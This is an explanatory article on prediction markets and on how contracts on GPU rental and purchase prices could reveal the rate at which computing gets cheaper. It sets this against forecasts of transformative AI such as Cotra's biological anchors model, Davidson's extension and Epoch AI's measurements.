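# Prediction markets on computing costs and on transformative AI

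## What is a prediction market, and what would it be asked about AI?

A prediction market trades contracts whose payoff depends on a future event or number, so the price serves as a forecast. People use these markets to bet on elections, inflation, interest rates and, most of all, sport. In 2026, markets also opened on the rental price of the chips that run AI systems. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy depend partly on how fast computing gets cheaper, and people disagree about both that rate and the date. A market on either question combines traders' differing views into a price, and anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it.

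### One contract, from listing to payment

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens, and nothing otherwise. For example, an exchange might list a contract that pays if the average price of renting one H100 for an hour is above $2.50 on 31 December. The H100 is a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes and AI companies use in large numbers. The exchange also publishes criteria that specify which day counts, which published average it will use, and what happens if the publisher stops publishing that average.

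Trading starts when two people disagree. If one will pay 45 cents for Yes and another will pay 55 cents for No, the exchange matches them, holds their combined dollar, and gives it to whoever turns out to be right. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper on the largest regulated American exchange, stresses that the exchange takes no position of its own, so every contract needs both a buyer and a seller. On Kalshi, trading firms such as Susquehanna act as market makers, posting offers on both sides. Under the terms in Interactive Brokers' *ForecastEx Forecast Contracts*, the most a buyer can gain is $1.00 minus the price she paid.

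A third trader, who has studied the supply of chips, puts the chance of Yes at 60%. If she buys a contract at 45 cents, she has a 60% chance of gaining 55 cents and a 40% chance of losing 45 cents. Her expected gain is 15 cents, a third of her stake, so she buys. After she has bought all the contracts on offer at 45 cents, the next seller wants 46 cents, and the one after that wants 48. She has a reason to keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents, where her expected gain on another contract is zero.

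She will probably stop sooner, because her money may run out, she may dislike the risk, or she may suspect that the person selling at 45 cents knows something she doesn't. If the contract pays only after many years, she also gives up the interest her money could have earned elsewhere. But she doesn't have to hold the contract until the end. If the price rises to 58 cents in October, she can sell and keep the 13-cent gain.

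Most people read a price of 45 cents as a 45% chance, which is fine for most purposes. Strictly, as Diercks and colleagues point out, the price is a "risk-neutral" probability, which a risk premium can push away from the actual chance. A company that would suffer if chips became expensive might pay 50 cents for a contract that it thinks has a 45% chance of paying out, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss. The distortion is probably small for chip rentals, but it could be large for an event that changes what money is worth.

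On 31 December somebody has to decide who won. This step is called resolution, and exchanges handle it differently. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the criteria, according to a January 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Polymarket, its main rival, leaves disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on a vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so everyone has a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to choose, and the true answer is usually the obvious choice.

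A question that depends on an ordinary word, such as "intelligence", can leave traders much more to argue about than one that depends on a published number. Markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl in February 2026 drew about $57 million in trading volume. She appeared briefly in the background of the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics without a microphone. *It's Not On The House* (2026), an account by the law firm Steptoe, reports that Polymarket resolved the question to Yes. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument. Its staff could not establish whether she had sung, so the exchange froze trading and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No.

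### From a ladder of contracts to a distribution

A single contract gives only one probability, so to get a forecast of a number, an exchange lists a strike ladder, which is a set of event contracts on that number at rising thresholds. The difference between two neighboring prices gives the probability that the number will fall between those thresholds. In an example from Diercks and colleagues, in July 2025 a contract that the Federal Reserve's interest rate would be above 4% in December last traded at 40 cents, and the contract for above 4.25% at 22 cents. The 18-cent difference gives an 18% chance of a rate above 4% but no higher than 4.25%.

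Go back to the chip, and suppose that Yes costs $0.95 at a threshold of $1 an hour, $0.70 at $2, $0.25 at $3 and $0.05 at $4. Subtracting each price from the one before it gives the probability of each range, and multiplying by the middle of the range gives its share of the expected value:

| Rental price per hour | Probability | Midpoint | Probability × midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 0.05 | $0.50 | $0.025 |
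| $1 to $2 | 0.25 | $1.50 | $0.375 |
| $2 to $3 | 0.45 | $2.50 | $1.125 |
| $3 to $4 | 0.20 | $3.50 | $0.700 |
| $4 to $5 | 0.05 | $4.50 | $0.225 |
| Total | 1.00 | | $2.45 |

The expected price is about $2.45, based on two assumptions. The first is that all prices within a range are equally likely, which is fairly harmless and allows the calculation to use midpoints. The second is that the probability reaches zero at $5, which nothing in the four prices supports. If the last 5% of probability were spread evenly from $4 to $10, the expected price would rise to about $2.58. The median, the price with a 50% chance on either side, would stay at about $2.44, so it is the safer figure to quote when the top range has no upper limit.

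People also trade least at the ends of a ladder, and Diercks and colleagues warn that prices there can be stale. They build each distribution outward from the most likely outcome, so that a stale price at the edge doesn't distort the middle. Kalshi's prices also cannot go below 1 cent or above 99, so a one-in-a-thousand event can look like a one-in-a-hundred event. Traders correct some inconsistent prices because they can profit from them. If Yes at $3 cost 30 cents while Yes at $2 cost 28, a trader could buy Yes at $2 and No at $3 for a total of 98 cents and collect at least $1 whatever happened.

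### Money, play money and scores

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Kalshi opened in 2021 under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) as a Designated Contract Market, the same legal category as the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Polymarket grew offshore. In a 2022 order against Polymarket's operator, the CFTC held that contracts of this kind are swaps, which a firm may offer only on a registered exchange. By January 2026, Polymarket was moving onshore.

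Kalshi and Polymarket reward traders for making a profit, which a trader can do only where she thinks the price is wrong and finds someone to take the other side of the bet. This draws traders towards whatever other people are betting on. Astral Codex Ten put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

Manifold works in much the same way, but users write their own questions and trade in a play currency called mana. Good traders gain a larger balance and a reputation. This makes it easy to ask about anything, including AI, but gives traders little reason to do a month of research to correct a price.

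Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter a probability, or a whole distribution for a date or quantity, and the site combines their entries into a community forecast. *Prediction as sport* (2015), a working paper from the British innovation foundation Nesta, calls this method a prediction poll, in contrast to a market. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and rankings, and in some tournaments with prizes. Under its scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by entering exactly what she believes. She can also score well by agreeing with everyone else, which would earn her nothing in a market. She doesn't tie up or risk any money, even on a question that may stay open until 2050.

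### Betting on science

Scientists bet against each other long before anyone built an exchange for it. Wired traces the practice to 1600, when Johannes Kepler bet his rival Christian Longomontanus that he could derive the formula for the orbit of Mars in eight days, though it took him five years. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, wanted to formalize this kind of betting. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that universities reward researchers for being popular rather than right, and proposed a market in what he called "idea futures".

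Hanson's mechanism is an older version of the event contract. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other worth $10 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank runs no risk. If people then trade the rain coupon at $3.20, they put the chance of rain at 32%. Researchers could bet on a theory in the same way, using coupons tied to a scientific claim and a panel of judges to rule on it. Hanson's example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast. Geologists accepted the theory in the 1960s. Wegener could have offered bets at one to four, in effect claiming that his theory had at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet money to lower it.

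Some of the details anticipate the difficulties of betting on AI. Hanson allowed judges to postpone a verdict, or to award a claim 98% instead of all or nothing. The judges' fee came out of the coupons still in circulation, which gave traders a reason to sell once a question was no longer in doubt. A foundation that wanted an answer could pay for an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and loses money only to people who move the price towards the eventual verdict. The bank holding the stakes could pay interest on them, or traders could stake shares or bonds instead of cash. Two years later, Hanson made the case again for a wider public in *Idea Futures*, an article for the futurist magazine Extropy. He asked there, among other questions, when AIs would be competing for people's jobs.

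The proposal led to the Foresight Exchange, a play-money web game that Sean Morgan started. Players could add claims, and by June 1996 over 1,500 players were betting on more than 200 questions, according to Hanson's web page *Idea Futures*, which has the same title as the article. Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) compared the game's past prices with what happened and found a good match. Claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time and claims at 80 cents about 80%, according to Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts Closing Up Nine Points*.

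The Foresight Institute, a group concerned with future technologies, ran a separate real-money market for its members and invested the money in a share index fund. The institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists some early prices on computing and AI. Members put the chance that the first intelligence in a computer would be an "upload", a copy of the structure of a particular brain, at 52–55%. They put the chance of an upload before 2030 at 20–60%. The lower figure is the most anyone would pay and the higher is the least anyone would accept, so with a 40-point gap the price gave almost no information. The market's odds that someone would use protein synthesis to make reliable computing elements by 2015 fell from 81–94% to 50–60% within a year.

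Hanson himself wrote one of the claims, that world product would double between 2025 and 2030, which would require growth of almost 15% a year. The claim stood at 25 to 50%. He reasoned that if the world economy went from doubling every 15 years to doubling every five, something fundamental would have changed.

### Two questions about AI

Hanson's claim is close to what people now call transformative AI, but it does not mention AI. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns only effects, whereas artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by ability, as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The two could arrive years apart. A laboratory might have AGI with no visible effect on economic growth, because firms are slow to adopt it or governments restrict it. AI that still fails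 at much of what people do could also transform the economy by being very good at a few things. A contract on AGI must also replace "matches people" with a test that somebody can carry out. Each contract does this differently, so two prices for "AGI by 2030" may refer to different events.

Astral Codex Ten listed AGI among the questions that important disagreements depend on but the big exchanges neglect. Some of these questions have long horizons, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve. The exchanges have little reason to work on these problems while sports markets are so profitable.

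A more modest plan is to use a market to estimate one input to a forecast of transformative AI. Suppose two forecasters agree on how much computation transformative AI would take but disagree about when anyone could afford it. One expects price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys, to double every two years, and the other expects it to double every four, so over eight years one expects a sixteenfold gain and the other a fourfold gain. A ladder of contracts on computing costs would give them a shared starting figure, and would start paying one at the other's expense well before the eight years ended. Forecasters in other fields have begun to use markets in this way. Marginal Revolution's *The Kalshi Citizen Debt Forecast (CDF)* (2026) points to work at Kalshi's research arm on using market data to improve other forecasts.

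A more ambitious market would price the arrival of transformative AI itself. That price would reflect what the cost of computing leaves out, such as better algorithms, regulation, and whether more computation leads to AGI at all. But the contract would be harder to trade than the one on chips. Anyone can look up December's chip rental price in January, and the winner's dollar still buys about what it did when she placed the bet. A contract on transformative AI might run for decades, and no published index measures whether AI has become transformative. By the time the contract pays out, the economy might also have changed so much that a dollar matters far less to the winner than it does today, or far more.

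## How much do AI forecasts depend on how fast computing gets cheaper?

Many forecasts of transformative AI estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody could afford that much. The date depends on the price of computing, how much AI companies spend, and how quickly researchers learn to get more out of the same hardware. A modest error about hardware prices shifts the date by less than a year while spending keeps doubling every year, but can shift it by six years if spending levels off before then.

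### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of this kind in 2020, as a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It gives the probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by a given year. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she meant AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster. When she posted the model online as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had not settled many of the inputs.

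Cotra started with the computation that transformative AI would require, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Nobody knew how much more computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra borrowed figures from biology. These included the computation that a human brain performs over a lifetime and the far larger amount that went into evolution. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, lists six such "anchors" in its summary of the model. Cotra spread 90% of her probability across them and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

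To estimate the price of computing, she next assumed that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, after a millionfold gain. Lennart Heim points out in *Transformative AI and Compute* that hardware gained twice as many powers of ten between the 1960s and the 2020s as this ceiling allows. Without the ceiling, 75 years of doubling at that rate would bring a billionfold gain.

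Heim also lists the improvements that Cotra could foresee over about 20 years. Better transistors would give a factor of 3, and chips designed for AI a factor of 6. Three more factors of 2 would come from manufacturers spreading their research costs over more years, from lower markups as new chips replaced old ones less often, and from larger production runs with more specialized designs. Together, these multiply to 144, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Her 2.5-year figure is slightly more optimistic than this list, but she also expected some help from technologies she couldn't foresee, or from exotic ones such as optical computing.

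Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. After that, it would grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. For comparison, the Apollo program cost around 0.5% of American GDP for four years.

Cotra's last input was algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, and she assumed they would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. She capped the total reduction at between tenfold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

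The model multiplies price-performance by spending. In Cotra's revised figures for 2025, a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷. After an adjustment for better algorithms, the model calculates how much of the probability in the first step lies below that number, and does the same for every later year. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the model gave an 8% chance that somebody could afford the necessary computation by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra put her own median date at 2050.

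In August 2022 she moved her forecast for transformative AI to 2040, partly because her starting price for computing had been too high. She had used an outdated Nvidia chip, whose successor was two to three times as powerful. She had also used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, while big companies paid two to three times less, and had assumed that chips would run at a third of their peak speed, when AI companies were reaching about half. Together these corrections made computing nearly ten times cheaper, equivalent to about eight years of progress at her assumed rate, which she did not change. A more important reason for the earlier date was that she now considered AI transformative enough if it could automate most AI research.

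Cotra thought the hardware forecast was the number in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", according to the passages Hadshar quotes. She had interviewed no hardware experts and read none of the chip industry's detailed forecasts. She trusted her figures only until about 2040. A prediction market would give people who know the industry a reason to correct her forecast.

### How later models treat hardware

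Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in a 2023 report. His model uses effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the quality of the software. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten.

Davidson simulates the rate of hardware progress, which Cotra had entered as an assumption. In his model, money and labor go into hardware research, research makes chips cheaper, and AI does more of the research as it improves. In the median run, price-performance doubles every 3.1 years ten years before AI can do every cognitive task in the economy, and every 0.3 years one year before. If he is right, today's trend is a poor guide to the last few years before full automation, and a contract on near-term hardware prices would not cover those years.

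Epoch AI's successor to Cotra's model also lets the user adjust hardware price-performance, along with investment and algorithmic progress. The main difference is that Epoch estimates the required computation from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it, and leaves biology out.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, another group of forecasters, guesses AI must be able to complete tasks that take humans between a few weeks and a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets all help AI reach that point, and a trend in task length combines their effects.

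### Three prices for "compute"

When people say compute is getting cheaper, they may mean the purchase price of a unit of performance, the hourly rent of a particular chip, or the price of having AI do a fixed task. These prices can change at very different rates.

The purchase price per unit of performance is a chip's price divided by the number of operations it can perform per second. Most published trends use this measure. It leaves out the cost of electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes. It also leaves out how long the chip will last and how much of that time it will be in use, both of which affect how many operations each dollar buys.

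The hourly rent covers running costs and the owner's profit, but the rent of one chip is a poor guide to the cost of an operation. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, and a new chip three times as fast comes on the market at $4.50 an hour. Anyone who can get the new chip pays 40% less per operation, even though the H100's rent hasn't changed. If the new chip were plentiful, customers would switch to it until the H100's rent fell to about $1.50. In a shortage they can't all switch, and the H100's rent may even rise.

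The price of a fixed capability has fallen much faster than either. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running AI models on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 every year, halving roughly every four to five months. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this decline. Much of the rest comes from better algorithms, which let a smaller model match last year's large one. These prices are for using a finished model, whereas Cotra asked about the cost of training a new one.

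The benchmark figure includes algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model counts separately, so using that figure for hardware in her model would count algorithmic progress twice.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computation halves every 1.7 years, and the interval implies a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

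To get this figure, Epoch took quarterly sales of 24 types of AI chip. For each quarter, it divided the total peak performance of the chips sold by what buyers had spent on them, adjusted for inflation, so chips that took a larger share of spending counted for more. It then fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 quarters.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. The H100 and the closely related H200 fell from 86% of spending at the end of 2023 to 1% at the end of 2025. Their performance per dollar rose by just a quarter over the three years, while the average across all chips rose two and a half times. Nearly all the gain came from buyers switching to a new generation, so a contract tied to the H100 alone would have missed most of it.

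Because the path is so uneven, the estimated trend depends on how it is fitted. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives growth of about 40% a year, or a halving time of about two years. A much longer comparison supports Epoch's figure. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but is around 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, doubling every 1.7 years, although two chips are weak evidence for a trend.

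Older studies give a wider range. AI Impacts, a project that collects historical data for AI forecasting, describes a series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber in which the computing power that a dollar buys grew tenfold roughly every five years from 1940 to 2014, doubling about every 1.6 years. Between 2000 and 2014 it grew tenfold every four years. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found slower progress in a data set of 470 GPUs, with a doubling time of 2.46 years (error range 2.24 to 2.72). For the GPUs that AI researchers tended to use, they found a doubling time of 2.07 years.

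Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as an operation. Our World in Data uses a chip's speed on 32-bit numbers, but AI companies now train models with shorter numbers, which the same chip can process faster. Cotra expected a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to bring a one-time doubling of price-performance. Epoch multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so the same switch would bring no gain on its measure.

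The choice of price matters too. Google and Amazon make AI chips mainly for their own use, so Epoch AI prices those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. For most chips, Epoch also uses one typical price throughout, so it misses later discounts.

People who agree about past computing prices can still disagree about which curve to extend. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* examines a long historical series in which the growth rate seems to rise. With steady exponential growth from 2023, computing would be about 10 times cheaper by 2030 (a halving time of 2.1 years). On the accelerating curve, it would be about 1,000 times cheaper (a halving time of 0.7 years). Epoch's measurements for 2023–2025 are much closer to the steady exponential.

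### When the halving time matters

If the cost of computing halves every two years, computing becomes about 1,000 times cheaper over 20 years. If halving takes three years, it becomes about 100 times cheaper, and if it takes four, 32 times. Because spending is also growing and algorithms are improving, these differences may shift forecasts by less than the decades their size suggests.

The effects of hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency can be added together as doublings of effective compute per year. If hardware costs halve every two years, they contribute half a doubling each year. If spending and algorithmic efficiency each double every year, they contribute one doubling apiece, for a total of 2.5 a year. If transformative AI needs 20 doublings, or about a million times as much effective compute as AI companies use today, reaching that level would take eight years at this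 rate.

The table shows the same calculation for other halving times, and for a slower scenario in which spending is flat and algorithmic efficiency doubles every three years. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Hardware halving time | Fall in cost over 20 years | 20 doublings if spending and algorithms double yearly | 20 doublings if spending is flat and algorithms double every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
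| 2 years | about 1,000-fold | 8.0 years | 24 years |
| 3 years | about 100-fold | 8.6 years | 30 years |
| 4 years | 32-fold | 8.9 years | 34 years |

Lengthening the halving time from two years to three adds seven months to the wait in the fast world and six years in the slow one. More generally, if *T* is the wait for *N* doublings and *h* is the halving time, a small increase in *h* raises *T* by about *T*²/(*N* × *h*²) times that increase. The effect grows with the square of the wait, so tripling the wait from 8 years to 24 makes the effect nine times as large.

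The same pattern appears within the uncertainty of Epoch's estimate. Moving from the low end of its interval, 1.4 years, to the high end, 2.3 years, shifts the date by about ten months in the fast world and by seven years in the slow one.

Since 2020 the actual pace has been faster than in either. Astral Codex Ten cites a comparison by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to estimate that effective compute for the largest training runs was growing 10.7-fold a year. At that pace, 20 doublings would take 5.8 years. If hardware stopped improving, they would take about seven years.

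Spending cannot double every year for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to 1% of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, in a little over eight years. Someone who thinks transformative AI needs 20 doublings would expect it at about that time, but 30 doublings would take longer. If spending then went flat and algorithms slowed to a doubling every three years, reaching 30 would take about 19.5 years in total with the price of computing halving every two years, and 24.4 with it halving every three. Davidson's median requirement, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 43 doublings beyond GPT-3. How fast computing gets cheaper therefore matters most to people who think transformative AI needs much more computation than spending growth can provide.

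Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar test with real forecasts. In 2022 the institute held a tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The superforecasters' answers implied that computing costs would halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 in Cotra's model, and that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, compared with her 2.5. Using these and their other inputs in Cotra's model moved its median date from 2050 to about 2090.

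Most of the shift came from hardware prices and spending, and spending mattered more. Ceilings aside, the slower hardware trend removes about four doublings over 25 years, and the slower spending trend removes about seven. Because the superforecasters expected so little growth in spending, the hardware trend also matters in the scenario they forecast.

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch estimates that it improved by about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not optimize for it directly. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close to what happened, as Astral Codex Ten found in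 its review, so even a perfect prediction market in hardware prices, opened in 2020, would have corrected very little of her error. When Crox put Epoch's rates for computation and algorithms into Davidson's model, the predicted date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. Adding a new estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate moved the date to about 2030.

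### Doubts about the method

Some critics think that forecasters learn little from counting FLOP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her estimates of the computation required span more than 20 orders of magnitude. It concludes that the report should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive. Twenty orders of magnitude is 66 doublings, which would take 27 years in the fast world above and 80 in the slow one. The difference between a two-year and a three-year halving time is small compared with that range.

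Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms but defends the model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date of transformative AI. One reviewer of Cotra's draft goes further and compares it to a climate model, which is better than extending a line through past temperatures because it represents the causes. The reviewer argues that someone who thinks AI will run out of training data before computation can still use the framework by raising the requirement and replacing the trend in algorithms with one in data.

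Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method because he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to discover a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, much as no amount of money would have bought an airplane in 1900. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation. It concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI well before the 2050s.

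With inputs from the tournament's superforecasters, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that somebody could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2070. But when the superforecasters directly estimated the chance of transformative AI by that year, their median answer was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as world GDP growing by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters might have thought that transformative AI needed far more computation than Cotra estimated, or that computation wasn't the main obstacle.

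The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model, despite its detail, amounted to an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Astral Codex Ten answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it turns this one into a date. But it agrees with Nostalgebraist that the result could depend on one or two rough guesses, including the one about algorithms.

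Hobbhahn made the more practical objection that Cotra's model was overconfident because she entered the halving time of computing costs as a single number instead of a range of values that could change over time. A strike ladder on computing costs would produce such a distribution, at least for the years in which people are willing to trade.

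## How must a contract be written to reveal the rate at which computing gets cheaper?

A strike ladder gives a distribution only for the number its contracts are based on, and nobody publishes an official cost of computing. Whoever writes the contract has to define one by choosing a cost, a chip, a measure of the chip's performance, a date and a source. Most of the contracts that exchanges opened or planned in 2026 use the hourly rent of a single Nvidia chip. That suits a company that rents the chip, but it doesn't reveal how fast computing gets cheaper, because that trend comes mostly from new chips replacing old ones.

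### Choosing a cost and a chip

The two candidates for the price that the contract tracks are a chip's purchase price and its rental price. The price of having AI do a fixed task is unsuitable because it also falls when algorithms improve.

Purchase prices are closer to the cost of production. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives median asking prices for eight-GPU servers, equivalent to $40,555 per new H100 and $68,035 per B300, a later Nvidia chip. The B300 costs 1.68 times as much but performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second, so each operation costs about a quarter less. But large buyers may not pay the asking price.

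The rental price of a chip includes running costs, which the purchase price leaves out, but it also rises when chips are scarce. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, reported that the hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, according to an index from the data firm Ornn. The cost of making a B200 can't have doubled in six weeks. Tunguz found that the jumps coincided with releases of new AI models, which suggests that customers were competing for too few chips. The B200's premium over the older H200 also grew, from $0.28 an hour to $1.80.

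The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) quotes the economist Federico Bandi, who argues that the price of compute depends both on the cost of chips and energy and on how much AI work is worth to customers. Both matter for estimating how much computation a company can afford next year, but someone who wants the long-run trend in hardware would prefer to leave out the effect of scarcity on prices.

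A contract on one chip is also affected by that chip's aging. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rent falling from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely changing, at $2.80 in March 2026. Buyers were moving to much faster chips during those last eight months, so a contract on the H100 alone could miss a continuing fall in the cost of computing. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) weighs age against demand in forecasting the H200's rent. The chip will be two generations old by January 2027, which should lower its rent, but a jump in demand could raise it again.

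### Measuring performance

To compare generations of chips, the contract must divide each chip's rent by the work it does. Nvidia's data sheets give several speeds for each chip, depending on the length of the numbers it processes. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second and the B200 about 2,250 trillion, or 2.3 times as many. With 32-bit numbers, the B200 is less than 20% faster. The B200 can also process 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and does so about 4.5 times as fast as the H100 processes 8-bit numbers. If a contract mentions "operations" without specifying the length of the numbers, traders must guess which of these ratios will count.

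Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high as these. The higher figures apply only with "sparsity", when half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros that the chip can skip. Most training runs don't use sparsity, so the contract should specify the "dense" speed, which is the speed without skipping.

Even the dense speed is a peak, and AI companies reach only about half of it in training. If a new chip reaches a smaller share of its peak than the old one did, perhaps because its memory has improved less than its peak speed, the published figures will exaggerate the improvement. Measuring the speed that chips achieve would solve this problem, but somebody would have to run a standard test, and the results would again include algorithmic progress, because they would improve as programmers tuned their software. The published 16-bit speed is a cruder measure, but anyone can look it up.

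At that speed an H100 performs 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour and a B200 performs 8.10 × 10¹⁸. CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) lists rents for both chips on 5 May 2026 in three tiers of data center. In the middle tier the H100 cost $3.29 an hour and the B200 $6.04. Dividing rent by operations gives 92 cents per 10¹⁸ operations on the H100 and 75 cents on the B200, which is 19% less.

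CCIR is a little-known publisher, so it helps to try rents from other sources. SemiAnalysis gives one more pair, and *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) gives another, made up of Ornn's rent for the B200 and the H100 rent implied by prices on Kalshi.

| Source of the rents | H100 rent | B200 rent | H100, per 10¹⁸ operations | B200, per 10¹⁸ operations | Saving on the B200 |
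|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIR, top tier, 5 May 2026 | $6.88 | $11.30 | $1.93 | $1.40 | 28% |
| CCIR, middle tier, 5 May 2026 | $3.29 | $6.04 | $0.92 | $0.75 | 19% |
| CCIR, bottom tier, 5 May 2026 | $2.57 | $5.98 | $0.72 | $0.74 | −2% |
| SemiAnalysis, March (H100) and April (B200) 2026 | $2.80 | $3.68 | $0.79 | $0.45 | 42% |
| Armani, mid-August 2026 | about $2.75 | $6.17 | $0.77 | $0.76 | 1% |

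The B200 saves money per operation only when it rents for less than 2.3 times the price of the H100. In the bottom tier and in the August figures, it rented for about 2.3 times as much, so customers saved almost nothing by using it.

That is roughly what one should expect when customers can switch freely between the chips. So even perfect measurements of two chips' rents on the same day don't show how fast computing gets cheaper. One has to compare the price of the cheapest computation available on one date with the price of the cheapest available some years later, whichever chips provide it.

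### From two prices to a halving time

Suppose a fixed amount of computation costs *P*₁ on one date and *P*₂ on another date *T* years later. If the cost falls at a steady rate, the halving time *h* is

*h* = *T* × ln 2 / ln(*P*₁/*P*₂)

The number of halvings between the two dates is ln(*P*₁/*P*₂) / ln 2, and dividing *T* by that number gives the years per halving.

According to SemiAnalysis figures, 10¹⁸ operations cost $1.86 on an H100 in the second half of 2023 and $0.45 on a B200 in April 2026. The cost fell fourfold in about two and a half years, halving every 1.25 years. On the H100 alone, it fell only to $0.79, halving every 2.0 years, so a contract tied to that chip would have considerably understated the pace. The 1.25-year halving time is probably too short for a long-run trend, because part of the fall came from the end of the 2023 shortage of AI chips.

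A forecaster can apply the formula to the future by taking both prices from a forward curve, which shows the prices that the market currently implies for a series of future dates. Kalshi publishes forward curves for the rental prices of the B200, the H200 and the older A100 (Markets Media, *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves*, 2026). It derives them from event contracts that are already trading (The Next Web, *Kalshi builds a forward curve for computing power*). Two points from the B200 curve would only show how fast the B200 loses value. To measure the rate at which computing gets cheaper, the forecaster needs the cost per operation on the best chip available at each date.

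Suppose the market implies a cost of 80 cents per 10¹⁸ operations in December 2026 and 60 cents in December 2027. The formula then gives a halving time of 0.693/0.288, or 2.4 years. An error of 5% in the later price would change this estimate to 2.0 or 2.9 years. If the dates were three years apart and costs fell at the same pace, the same error would change it only to 2.3 or 2.6 years. Kalshi's curves reach at most a year ahead, so they are badly suited to this calculation even apart from the problem of the single chip.

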